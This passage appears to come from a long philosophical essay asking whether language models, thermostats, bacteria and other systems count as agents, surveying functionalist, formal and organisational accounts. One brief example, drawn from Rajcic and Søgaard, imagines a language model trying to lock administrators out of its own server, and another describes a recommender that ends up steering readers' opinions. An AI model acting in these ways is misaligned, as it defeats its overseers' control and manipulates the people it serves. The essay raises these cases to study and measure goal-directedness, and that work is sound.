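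On Butlin's account, whether a language model is an agent depends on how it was trained. A model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, even if people later use it to write whole pages, because its predictions during training had no effect on the text that came next. A model trained by reinforcement on tasks with many steps, where each command changes what the model sees next, would be an agent, while a bacterium probably would not. On the organisational account, the bacterium is an agent and the model is not.

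These verdicts differ because defenders of functional equivalence disagree about which functions are relevant. They can't settle this just by consulting intuitions about thermostats. A good list should consist of capacities that work together and help predict what a system will do, as Chai and Railton claim theirs does.

### Pumps, wings and agents

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different materials or mechanisms can carry it out. The argument from other biological functions has two premises:

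1. Whether something pumps or flies depends on what it does, not on what it is made of.
2. Whether something is an agent also depends on what it does, not on what it is made of.
3. So anything that does what agents do is an agent, whatever it is made of.

The claim about pumping and flying is clearly true. Surgeons can implant a mechanical pump that keeps a patient's blood moving, and aeroplanes fly on metal wings that don't flap. The material still matters, since nobody could make a working heart out of glass wool. A computer simulation of a heart can't replace the pump either, because it moves no blood. But this doesn't rule out software agents, because a program can actually delete a file or send a payment.

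The claim about agency needs its own defence, because not every biological category is defined by function, as pumping is. A robot that gave milk and had fur would not be a mammal, since being a mammal depends on ancestry. The best reason to think agency is more like pumping is that persistence and plasticity, the features usually used to identify it, can be defined without reference to material or ancestry.

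Dung adds that the brains of children and adults differ, though both can be agents. He also finds it implausible that an AI system identical to a human in behaviour and function would not be an agent. He accepts that researchers could discover that agency is not multiply realisable, but he rejects a definition that excludes AI systems before anyone has investigated.

The argument works against someone who thinks carbon is special, but defenders of the organisational account usually don't think that. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, who believes that no present-day computer could be an agent, accepts that living things could have a completely alien chemistry. He objects to computers because they do not produce and maintain themselves. If self-production is one of the things that agents do, then the organisational account is itself a kind of functional equivalence, with a much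 more demanding list of functions.

### Replacing a living thing part by part

A second argument tries to show that a machine could do everything relevant. The roboticist Hans Moravec put forward a version in 1988, and the philosopher David Chalmers another in 1995. They were concerned with minds and consciousness, and *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the steps for consciousness, with silicon chips replacing neurons. For agency, the argument would be:

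1. A living person is an agent.
2. If surgeons replace one of her cells with a device that does the same job, she is still an agent.
3. They could repeat this until she had no living cells left.
4. So something with no living cells could be an agent.

Some philosophers of consciousness reply that the person's experience would gradually fade while her behaviour stayed the same. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attributes this answer to Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, whose theory ties consciousness to a quantity called Φ, which would shrink to almost nothing as digital neurons replaced living ones. The same answer is harder to give about agency, because if the person still takes another route when her train is cancelled, and can still explain why, it isn't clear what part of her agency could have faded.

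The argument differs from the old puzzle about a heap of sand, though the two may look alike. In the puzzle, taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet taking them all away does. Each grain removed makes the heap slightly smaller, whereas each replacement device is meant to do everything relevant that the cell did. If it does, there are no small losses to add up, and replacing all the cells at once should be as harmless as replacing them gradually. The crucial question is what counts as doing "the same job".

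Moravec required each artificial neuron to have the same inputs and outputs as the original. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) objects that he and Marvin Minsky seem to have considered only electrical signals and ignored other states of the brain. Jaeger (2026), in *The Cyborg Myth*, makes this objection more general. Moravec's argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one as they rotted. A plank has a fixed shape and a known job, so a carpenter can make another that works just as well. But a neuron does more than carry electrical signals. It also responds to hormones and growth factors, interacts with cells that aren't neurons, and maintains itself, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings and its past. Jaeger concludes that nobody can write a complete list of a cell's functions in advance, so nobody can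 know that a device has them all.

He also points out that a swap takes time. The Athenians could repair their ship in dry dock, but surgeons can't switch a body off while they work on it. Because a cell is a discrete unit, life or mind might be lost at one particular swap, and Jaeger thinks only an experiment could show otherwise.

A functionalist has a good answer about interruptions. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, halt the circulation for a time, and then rewarm the patient. Most patients wake with their memories and plans intact. People also lose individual neurons throughout their lives and remain agents.

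The objection about unlisted functions is more serious, but it doesn't defeat the argument as it stands. The body replaces many of its own cells, including most of the lining of the gut within about a week, and no new cell is exactly like the old one, so a replacement has to match the original only in what matters for agency. A device could match in this way even if we couldn't check that it did, and the match is a premise of the thought experiment. Jaeger also argues that algorithms could never capture everything a living cell might do. If that is right, computer chips are the wrong replacements, though other kinds of device might still work.

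Jaeger came close to saying this himself in the podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (Brain Inspired, July 2026). The host asked whether he would still be the same person with a prosthetic hand, or with one neuron replaced by a simple logic unit. Jaeger agreed that replacing a few neurons would make no difference, at least for a while. He expected trouble later, because today's devices can't maintain themselves, so their owner would have to keep going to the "repair shop". He did not claim that complete replacement was impossible, but it would take devices that can improvise as cells do. He said that when ordinary devices would fail was an empirical question.

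This narrows the disagreement to devices that don't repair and rebuild themselves. If they did, the final result would be a living thing made of unusual materials, and Jaeger would have no reason to deny that it is an agent. If they don't, he and the functionalist disagree about a woman who still works and talks to her neighbours but needs technicians to service her brain. Needing outside maintenance doesn't normally stop people from being agents, as patients with pacemakers show. A defender of the organisational account can reply that the rest of a pacemaker patient's body still maintains itself, but would then have to explain why that makes the difference when the woman with the devices behaves just as she did before.

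Even if the replacement argument works, it shows only that an artificial system could be an agent if it had the organisation of a living one. Language models were not built by copying a person cell by cell, so a functionalist who claims that one is an agent has to show that it has the relevant functions.

### Whose goals they are

A common objection is that an artefact's goals are only borrowed:

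1. An agent acts towards goals of its own.
2. An artefact's goals come from its makers or users.
3. So an artefact is not an agent.

Dretske argued in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial system can't be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had written about artificial networks that learn. A program can develop strategies that no programmer gave it. Chai and Railton point to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself and made entirely new moves. AlphaZero found these strategies itself, but its developers chose winning as its goal.

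The usual reply is that every agent's goals come from somewhere. A bacterium's goals come from natural selection, and many of a child's ambitions come from parents and teachers. If a goal that comes from outside can't be the agent's own, then bacteria have no goals of their own, and people have very few.

An inability to revise its goals doesn't exclude a machine from basic agency. An objector might say that people, unlike AI systems, can examine the goals they grew up with and reject them. Formosa and colleagues argue along these lines, comparing current AI systems to people brought up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems that they can't critically revise. But oppressed people are still agents because they act towards goals, though they may lack full autonomy, the ability to direct their lives by values they have examined and accepted. Bacteria can't examine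 their goals at all, and Formosa and colleagues count them as agents in the basic sense.

Haidemariam, in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claims that newer AI systems can evaluate and revise their own goals. The article presents a theory and proposes ways of measuring this ability, so it is not yet evidence that any system has it. A system that replaces one sub-goal with another while working on a user's task has not obviously revised the goal of completing the task.

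It seems a mistake to decide whether a goal belongs to a system by asking who, if anyone, intended it. A designer has a purpose in mind when choosing a machine's goal, whereas natural selection has no purposes, so the bacterium can't have borrowed its goal from anyone. But a borrowed goal can become one's own, as when a child who learns the violin to please her parents comes to want to play it. A designer's intentions also don't fully determine what an artefact is for, because people find new uses for things.

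Butlin's better test is whether the goal explains what the system as a whole does. DQN's designers chose the game score as its reward, but the program's own learning explains why it gives up points now to score more later. By this test the goal belongs to DQN, in the modest sense that its moves can succeed or fail by the standard of that goal.

Jaeger would say that this is not enough. In the podcast he argued that nothing can be good or bad for a thing unless it has to work to stay in existence. DQN doesn't have to do that, since it can start another game when it scores nothing. But this is a different objection from the one about where goals come from.

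## Formal tests for agency

Applying a list of functions takes a good deal of judgement. Two people can agree that an agent has to pursue goals and still disagree about whether a particular robot is pursuing one. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Their definitions don't mention what a system is made of, so a defender of functional equivalence could adopt any of them. But the definitions conflict, sometimes over whether the same thermostat is an agent.

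### Goals against reflexes

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out that you can describe any system as a device, by stating which output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating a goal and working out which outputs would serve it. They then calculate which kind of description makes the system's actual behaviour more probable.

Suppose a robot enters a room with a red, a green, a blue and a yellow exit. Somebody shuffles the colours before each trial, and the robot leaves by the red exit five times running. A device that picks exits at random would do this with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001. Under the agent model, the robot wants one of the four colours, each equally likely in advance, and reaches the exit it wants 90% of the time. If it wants red, the probability of five reds is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The chance that it wants red is 1/4, so the probability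 of five reds under the agent model is about 0.148. (The other three goals add almost nothing.) This is about 151 times the probability under the random model.

We can add another rival model, in which the robot is a device built to approach red things and also succeeds 90% of the time. This model gives the robot's behaviour a probability of 0.59 and is favoured over the agent model by 4 to 1, although the behaviour is the same as before.

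The device model's win is somewhat unfair, because the agent model divided its probability among four colours, while whoever proposed the device had already seen the results. If the device could have been built for any of the four colours, the two models tie.

| Model of the robot | Probability of five reds | Odds for the agent model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants one of four colours | 0.148 | – |
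| Device that picks at random | 0.001 | 151 to 1 |
| Device built to approach red | 0.590 | 1 to 4 |
| Device built to approach one of four colours | 0.148 | 1 to 1 |

So the result depends on which rival models the experimenter includes. If the robot takes the red exit five times, that is strong evidence that it isn't choosing at random, but it can't show whether the robot wants the red exit or just reacts to red. To find out, the experimenter could put a glass wall in front of the red exit. A robot with a simple reflex would keep pushing against the glass, whereas an agent that knew the room would go round it.

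In general, write *x* for the inputs that a system has received and *y* for what it did. Orseau and colleagues average over many possible devices *d* and many possible goals *u*, giving each a weight *w* for how plausible it is in advance:

*M*(device) = Σ *w*(*d*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *d*)

*M*(agent) = Σ *w*(*u*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *u*)

If the two kinds of description start out equally likely, then

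*P*(agent | *x*, *y*) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

For the robot, this is over 99% if the only rival is the random device, and 20% if the only rival is the device built for red.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices were reflexes that fixed each move from the previous move and the kind of square in front. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were roughly 940 to 1 in favour of the agent model. They were nearly 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, even though 36 would have been enough, because a reflex was so unlikely to get there at all. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and did the same for one that turned whenever it met a wall. None of the agent models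 had avoiding walls as a goal, so the method could not have identified the second triangle as an agent with that goal.

In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for a different one. When the agent model had to keep a single goal throughout, the device model won by about a trillion to 1. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent model change goals occasionally, the agent model won by about 700 trillion to 1. These odds compare only the two models being tested, so even such large numbers don't make the winning model certain to be right.

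To remedy this, Orseau and colleagues consider allowing every possible device by including every computer program, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program ℓ bits long, so that shorter programs start out more plausible. But some of these programs contain a planner, which works out the best action for a given goal. Anyone can then redescribe an agent as a device by adding the planner's code, which lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits. This limits how far the evidence can favour the agent description, however long you watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Whether something counts as an agent then depends partly on how much computing the observer can do, and they accept that their definition is relative to an observer. It would be of little use to Dennett's Martians, who can calculate everything from physics.

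### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that "would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different ...", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The paper warns that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock fails the paper's definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper also points out that some systems have so few possible behaviours that describing them by a goal saves nothing.

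Their main illustration is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

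If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, its policy depends on what its actions achieve. The experimenter could also leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. The mouse should then aim left to end up on the right.

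Kenton and colleagues turn this into an experimental procedure. Let *D* be the mouse's choice and *U* whether it gets the cheese, and write *D̃* and *Ũ* for the rules that determine them. *D* is a decision aimed at *U* if

*P*(*D̃* | do(*Ũ* = *u*)) ≠ *P*(*D̃* | do(*Ũ* = *u*′))

for some settings *u* and *u*′, with every other rule held fixed, and if this difference disappears once *D* no longer affects anything. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the rule and doesn't just observe it. Further experiments separate ends from means. If the mouse's position stops making any difference to whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

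This method can distinguish between the two explanations of the robot's behaviour. We can cross its wires so that steering left takes it right, and give it time to learn. A robot that wants the red exit will relearn how to steer, but one with a fixed reflex will keep making the old movements and miss the exit.

A thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't. Butlin, by contrast, thinks a program remains an agent after its training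 stops.

An individual *E. coli* probably fails the test too. If a geneticist reversed the connection between its receptors and its motors, it would swim away from sugar without correcting itself, though its descendants might evolve to do so. Anyone who thinks bacteria are clearly agents will find the test too strict. Kenton and colleagues, however, regard it as a finding that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

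The test can also expose goals that nobody intended. Some researchers feared that a program recommending articles would push readers towards extreme opinions, because such readers are easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts, rather than real clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not help. If engineers build the model from data about past readers, a change in how readers' opinions respond to articles will change the model and therefore the program's recommendations. By their test, the program is then still trying to influence opinions.

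The proof that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals assumes, among other things, that agents notice every change an experimenter makes and always respond in the best way. Real animals do neither, so a mouse that is slow to learn could fail the test even though it badly wants the cheese. The procedure also wrongly counts a person and a robot as a single agent when they share one goal.

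### How much better than chance

Both of these tests sort systems into agents and non-agents, although Orseau and colleagues attach a probability to the answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how strongly a system's behaviour points to a goal. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal-based model predicts the behaviour than chance does.

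They first need to know what behaviour a goal predicts, and they don't want to assume that agents are perfect. For each level of success at the goal, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. When a system makes a single choice, this policy, π_β, picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the expected value of the action). If β is zero, it chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best action more reliably. For a goal *U* and *n* possible actions,

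MEG_U = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/*n*)]

where the average is over what the system really does. For a series of choices, MacDermott and colleagues add up the differences.

Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 80%, and the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices averages −0.50. The average for a model that treats the choice as a coin toss is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

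With four exits, the maximum score for each choice is log 4, or 1.39. The robot's five red exits therefore score 6.93, which corresponds to odds of 1,024 to 1 over chance. This is higher than 151 to 1 because the experimenter using MEG can choose the goal and level of competence that fit best, with no penalty for doing so. A device built to approach red would get the same score. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, whatever produces that behaviour, which makes it a fairly pure version of Dennett's idea.

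MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. A program had to cross from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while gusts of wind pushed it towards the edge. As they made its moves more random, its MEG score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four. The program still behaved perfectly, but its score for reaching the target fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted its moves, the score stayed high. The program was heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one they had set.

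The score depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter measures. If one of those outcomes is the system's own action, anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, since you can always say that its goal was to do what it did. If the experimenter doesn't measure the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness and doesn't prove that the system has no goals.

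Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problem is deeper. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every route is equally good, so wandering is indistinguishable from the best possible search for cheese. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These examples are weaker objections than they seem. If nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, the goal predicts its behaviour no better than chance, and MEG is zero. That seems right, since the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence about whether it has the goal.

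Their complaint about how finely to describe a goal is harder to dismiss. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or not to be hungry, and MEG can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behaviour. DiFrisco and Gawne make the same objection.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. What each should do depends on what the other will do, so a model of one mouse has to include that mouse's model of the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". The size of the calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because there can be a fact about something nobody can calculate, such as whether it will rain next month.

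### Measuring language models

MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless, because the text is its action. An experimenter needs some outcome beyond the text. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a model that tries to stop administrators from accessing the server it runs on. The outcome would then be whether the administrators still have access. But the experimenter would also have to run many alternative policies on the same server to see what each achieves, and because a language model has so many possible actions, this could take far too much computing.

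In 2025 Tom Everitt, who helped develop both causal tests, and colleagues proposed a more practical method for language models. Rajcic and Søgaard describe it as separating what a model can do from how *willing* it is to do it. The experimenters first measure the relevant abilities one at a time in controlled settings. They then calculate how well the model would do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with its actual performance.

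Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time when asked to do it separately. If it uses its abilities fully, it should complete the whole task about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If it manages only 50%, it is using about two thirds of its ability. A weaker model that gets each step right 80% of the time should complete the task about 33% of the time. If it does, it is less capable than the first model but more goal-directed.

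Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed, and encouraging them in the instructions made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

The method improves on MEG because it doesn't count a model's lack of ability as a lack of interest in the goal. But it measures how fully a model pursues a goal that the experimenters gave it, and would not detect a goal that they didn't know about. A model may also fall short because it lacks an ability that nobody measured, rather than the will to use the abilities it has. For example, it may be able to do each of five steps but unable to keep track of all five.

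Other researchers have looked inside the systems. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method from Xu and Rivera, who trained some networks with sparse feedback and others with frequent feedback. They assumed that sparse feedback makes a network more goal-directed, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their internal activity. This avoids having to list possible goals in advance. However, the classifier can be no better than the assumption about sparse feedback. If sparse feedback also changes a network in some other way, the classifier may be detecting that change instead of goal-directedness.

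### Whether the answer depends on the frame

All of these tests leave choices to the experimenter, such as which devices to allow, whether to count the designer, and which outcomes to measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that some such choice is unavoidable. They start from four conditions, largely due to Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. A "reference frame" is a set of choices about how to judge each condition. Their argument runs as follows:

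1. A system is an agent if and only if it meets all four conditions.
2. Whether it meets each condition depends on a choice of reference frame.
3. That choice is arbitrary.
4. So whether a system is an agent depends on an arbitrary choice.

Abel and colleagues support the second premise one condition at a time. For boundaries, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick can treat it either as an object or as part of himself. But choosing a boundary mainly determines which system you are asking about, and a person with a stick naturally has different abilities from a person alone. They anticipate this objection and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone.

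On the source of action, they cite Kenton and colleagues, who found that the result of their own test depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. If the experimenter leaves out the mouse's choice, the test labels the mouse's position as the decision. That looks like an ordinary mistake, which a fuller model would correct. Kenton and colleagues also give a better example, a program with two parts: a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" that chooses actions using those estimates. A detailed model of the program has two agents with different goals and a coarser model has one, but both models are accurate. The number of agents therefore depends on the level of detail, though there is at least one at both levels.

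Abel and colleagues argue that you can attribute a goal to anything that produces outputs. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour. To rule out such goals as meaningless, you need a further principle, such as Dennett's principle that a goal should be useful for prediction. They count this principle as part of the frame. But scientists in every subject reject hypotheses that predict nothing, and a goal that values all outcomes equally predicts nothing. Relying on this principle therefore makes goals no more arbitrary than other things scientists posit, such as electrons.

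Adaptation is a source of disagreement because the word has two senses. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts in one sense, but not in the other, since it always gives the same output for the same input. For example, engineers normally leave a language model's internal settings fixed while people use it, but if you tell the model that a command which used to save a file now deletes it, it will probably use a different command. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the model passes if your message counts as a change in how its actions work that it has learned about, and fails if the message is just one more input to a fixed policy. Still, whether the model adapts in each sense is a separate question with a definite answer.

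Abel and colleagues show that measuring agency requires choices, but not that those choices are arbitrary. In physics, a train's speed depends on the reference frame, yet engineers still think that trains really move. Physicists also have rules for converting measurements between frames, and they know which quantities are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues don't yet offer such rules or identify such quantities for agency. They say that they have no formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. Even their separate claims are mostly about "many" or "nearly all" systems, so some systems, perhaps including people, could count as agents in every frame anyone would have a good reason to use.

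### Free energy, pendulums and candles

Karl Friston's approach is more ambitious. It began as a theory of the brain and grew into a theory of anything that persists. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Life*, summarise his "free energy principle" as the claim that a system is something that appears to minimise a quantity called variational free energy. If *o* is what a system senses, *s* is the hidden state of its surroundings, and *q* is the system's estimate of that state, the free energy is

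*F* = KL[*q*(*s*), *p*(*s* | *o*)] − log *p*(*o*)

The KL term, which is never negative, measures how far the estimate *q* is from the best estimate possible given *o*. The other term, −log *p*(*o*), is the "surprise", which is large when the system senses something improbable. A system can therefore reduce its free energy by improving its estimate or by acting so that it senses what it expects. A human body is likely to be at 37 degrees and very unlikely to be at 30, so putting on a coat in the snow avoids a surprise.

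Baltieri and colleagues like that the principle applies at several scales at once, so a society, a person and the cells in her body could all be agents. They also mention the worry that, without further restrictions, everything might count as a system.

Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, turns this worry into an objection. A pendulum is most likely to be found hanging straight down. If it is knocked, it swings for a while and then settles back into that state. If minimising surprise just means staying in probable states or returning to them, a pendulum does it as well as a person. Nave concludes that a defender of the principle must choose between treating talk of goals as a convenience and believing in a "mathematically-motivated animism", in which pendulums really have goals. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, add that candles and power grids may fit the same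 statistical description. A candle flame, for example, recovers its shape after flickering in a draught.

The objection succeeds against the view that minimising free energy is enough to make something an agent. The other formal tests handle the pendulum better. Orseau and colleagues would compare its supposed goal with a simple law of motion, which predicts the swing at least as well, and Kenton and colleagues would point out that it never adapts. The free energy principle could still be useful for modelling things we have other reasons to call agents, which is roughly how López-Díaz and Gershenson use it.

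A defender could add that an agent must predict what its possible actions would lead to. This excludes pendulums and candles, but the added condition is then what identifies agents, and it closely resembles those functionalists already propose. It would also count as an agent one of Nave's examples, the control centre that holds Britain's electricity grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand and acts in advance, for instance by having a power station in Snowdonia release water from a mountain reservoir before millions of people make their morning coffee. A functionalist can accept that the centre is an agent of a limited kind. Nave denies it, because in a long blackout the centre would stop working but its wires and transistors would stay intact, whereas a bacterium deprived of energy falls apart.

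## Agency as the activity of a self-maintaining organisation

Like Nave, defenders of the organisational account think that a bacterium is an agent and a control centre is not, because only the bacterium depends on its own activity to keep existing. They have to say exactly how living things maintain themselves, since flames and hurricanes also keep going for a while, and explain how goals arise from that self-maintenance.

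### From Kant's tree to autopoiesis

The idea goes back to Kant, who asked in 1790 how a living thing differs from an artefact. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022) summarise his answer in *Teleology and the Organism*. Kant used the example of a tree, which produces other trees, makes itself larger, and has parts that preserve one another, as when the branches hold up the leaves and the leaves feed the branches. Each part of a clock is also there because of its place in the whole, but the parts don't produce one another, and no clock repairs itself or makes another clock. Kant called something a "natural purpose" only if its parts are there because of their place in the whole and also produce one another.

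Kant could not see how organisms were possible, because he recognised only two kinds of cause. In mechanical causation, one event brings about another. In the other kind, someone has an idea of an object and makes it. Blind mechanism seemed unable to produce a tree, and science couldn't appeal to a divine designer. So he held that we must think of organisms as purposes without claiming to know that they are, a view Desmond and Huneman still hold. A few years later, Friedrich Schelling objected that organisms look purposive because they are. Defenders of the organisational account agree with Schelling. Cuciniello (2025), in *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, argues that they go beyond Kant by accepting more than one kind of cause in nature, and by starting from how organisms produce themselves rather than from their resemblance to designed objects.

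In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the idea a modern form, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose products keep the network running and set it apart from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of a membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

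Maturana and Varela at first rejected any literal talk of purposes. Varela changed his mind after reading the philosopher Hans Jonas, who pointed out that a stone goes on existing without doing anything, whereas an organism must keep rebuilding itself. Jonas concluded that continuing to exist is the organism's own goal. That step is the most disputed in the account, and no one can test it without a clear description of self-production.

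Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis doesn't specify what is closed in a living thing. Maturana and Varela said only that a living thing is open to matter and energy but closed in its organisation. If "closed" just means that the processes form a circle, the water cycle qualifies, since sea water turns into vapour, cloud, rain, river and sea water again. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had a better idea, that an organism produces whatever brings about the changes inside it. Montévil and Mossio build on this but find Rosen's account too abstract to help a biologist pick out the relevant parts of a real cell.

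### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio distinguish processes from constraints. A process is a change that alters, uses up or produces something. A constraint acts on a process without being altered by it. For example, a sloping plank directs a ball that rolls down it, and the plank is the same afterwards.

Nothing is a constraint in itself, only in relation to a process and a timescale. *C* is a constraint on the process *A* → *B* over a timescale *τ* if:

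1. *A* → *B* happens differently when *C* is present.
2. *C* stays the same throughout *τ*, in the respects that matter to the process.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction takes a fraction of a second and leaves the enzyme intact. Over a longer period the enzyme wears out, and the cell has to make another. A riverbank likewise directs the water over an afternoon but erodes over centuries.

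One constraint, *C*₁, depends on another, *C*₂, if *C*₂ constrains a process that produces or repairs *C*₁. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other and has at least one other that depends on it. The plank and the ball don't form a closed set, because the ball does nothing to produce the plank.

Three parts of a cell are enough to show how this works:

| Part | What it channels | What it depends on |
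|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Diffusion: it stops the cell's chemicals from drifting away | Enzymes, which speed up the reactions that make its molecules |
| Transporters (proteins that let sugar through the membrane) | The flow of sugar into the cell | The membrane, which holds them in their working shape |
| Enzymes | Chemical reactions | Transporters, which control the supply of material for making more enzymes |

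A real cell has thousands more parts, including DNA and the machinery that reads it, but even these three form a circle. The membrane can both control the cell's chemistry and be a product of it because the two processes happen on different timescales. The membrane hardly changes while a sugar molecule passes through, and the cell renews it over a much longer period.

A cell with closure still depends on its surroundings, because it has to take in food and give off heat and waste. Gambarotto and Nahas explain how closure and this exchange are connected with an example from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. If gunpowder explodes in the open, its energy scatters. Inside a cannon, the barrel directs some of that energy into moving a ball, and physicists call this work. But somebody also had to do work to make the barrel. A cell uses some of the energy that its parts channel to rebuild those parts.

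A candle flame also maintains some of the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into the vapour that burns, and the hot gas rising from it draws in fresh air. But the flame doesn't make the wick or the wax, and it eventually destroys both. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, adds that the simplest self-organising systems have no parts with different jobs. A thin layer of oil heated from below can form a regular pattern of rising and sinking columns, but every molecule contributes to the pattern in the same way. He also says that a tornado can do nothing to keep itself going when the weather changes.

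Storms are a harder case than flames. A hurricane has an eye, a wall of cloud and bands of rain, and these affect one another. Barandiaran accepts that some thunderstorms fall between simple patterns and true organisations, though they don't last long and adapt very little. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, call it controversial whether such systems determine themselves in some simpler way. The definition of closure alone may therefore not exclude every storm. It is clearer that hurricanes aren't agents, because they don't regulate their exchanges with the sea and air.

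### What turns self-maintenance into agency

Barandiaran's 2025 paper restates the three conditions for minimal agency that he, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009. An agent must be an individual, be the source of what it does (as when somebody jumps rather than being blown over by the wind), and act according to a goal or norm. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from inside the patient, but they are not actions because they don't follow a goal or norm.

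Barandiaran illustrates the conditions with a protocell, a simplified model of a precursor to living cells. It consists of three reactions:

*A* → *B* + *W*

*B* → *C* + *M*

*C* + *F* → 2*A*

*F* is food and *W* is waste. The *M* molecules join up to form a membrane round the others. Each turn of the cycle begins with one molecule of *A* and ends with two, so the overall effect is

*F* → *A* + *M* + *W*

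The protocell turns food into more of its own chemistry, more membrane and some waste. If its membrane loses 100 molecules a minute, the cycle has to run at least 100 times a minute to replace them. At a slower rate, the membrane would shrink until it broke and the chemicals drifted apart. Food also has to enter fast enough to keep the cycle running, but not so fast that the protocell bursts. Barandiaran regards limits like these as norms set by the protocell's own organisation. If the membrane adjusts the flow of food and waste to stay within these limits, the protocell is a minimal agent.

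*E. coli* meets the conditions more obviously. Its membrane, transporters and enzymes form a closed set, which makes it an individual. It acts when it swims to sugar, using filaments and motors that it has built and powers itself, but not when a current carries it there. Sugar supplies what it needs to keep rebuilding its parts, so swimming towards sugar is a success, and swimming towards a useless chemical that triggers the same receptors is a mistake. Defining goals this way has an advantage over defining them by natural selection, because an *E. coli* assembled from scratch would still have the same goals.

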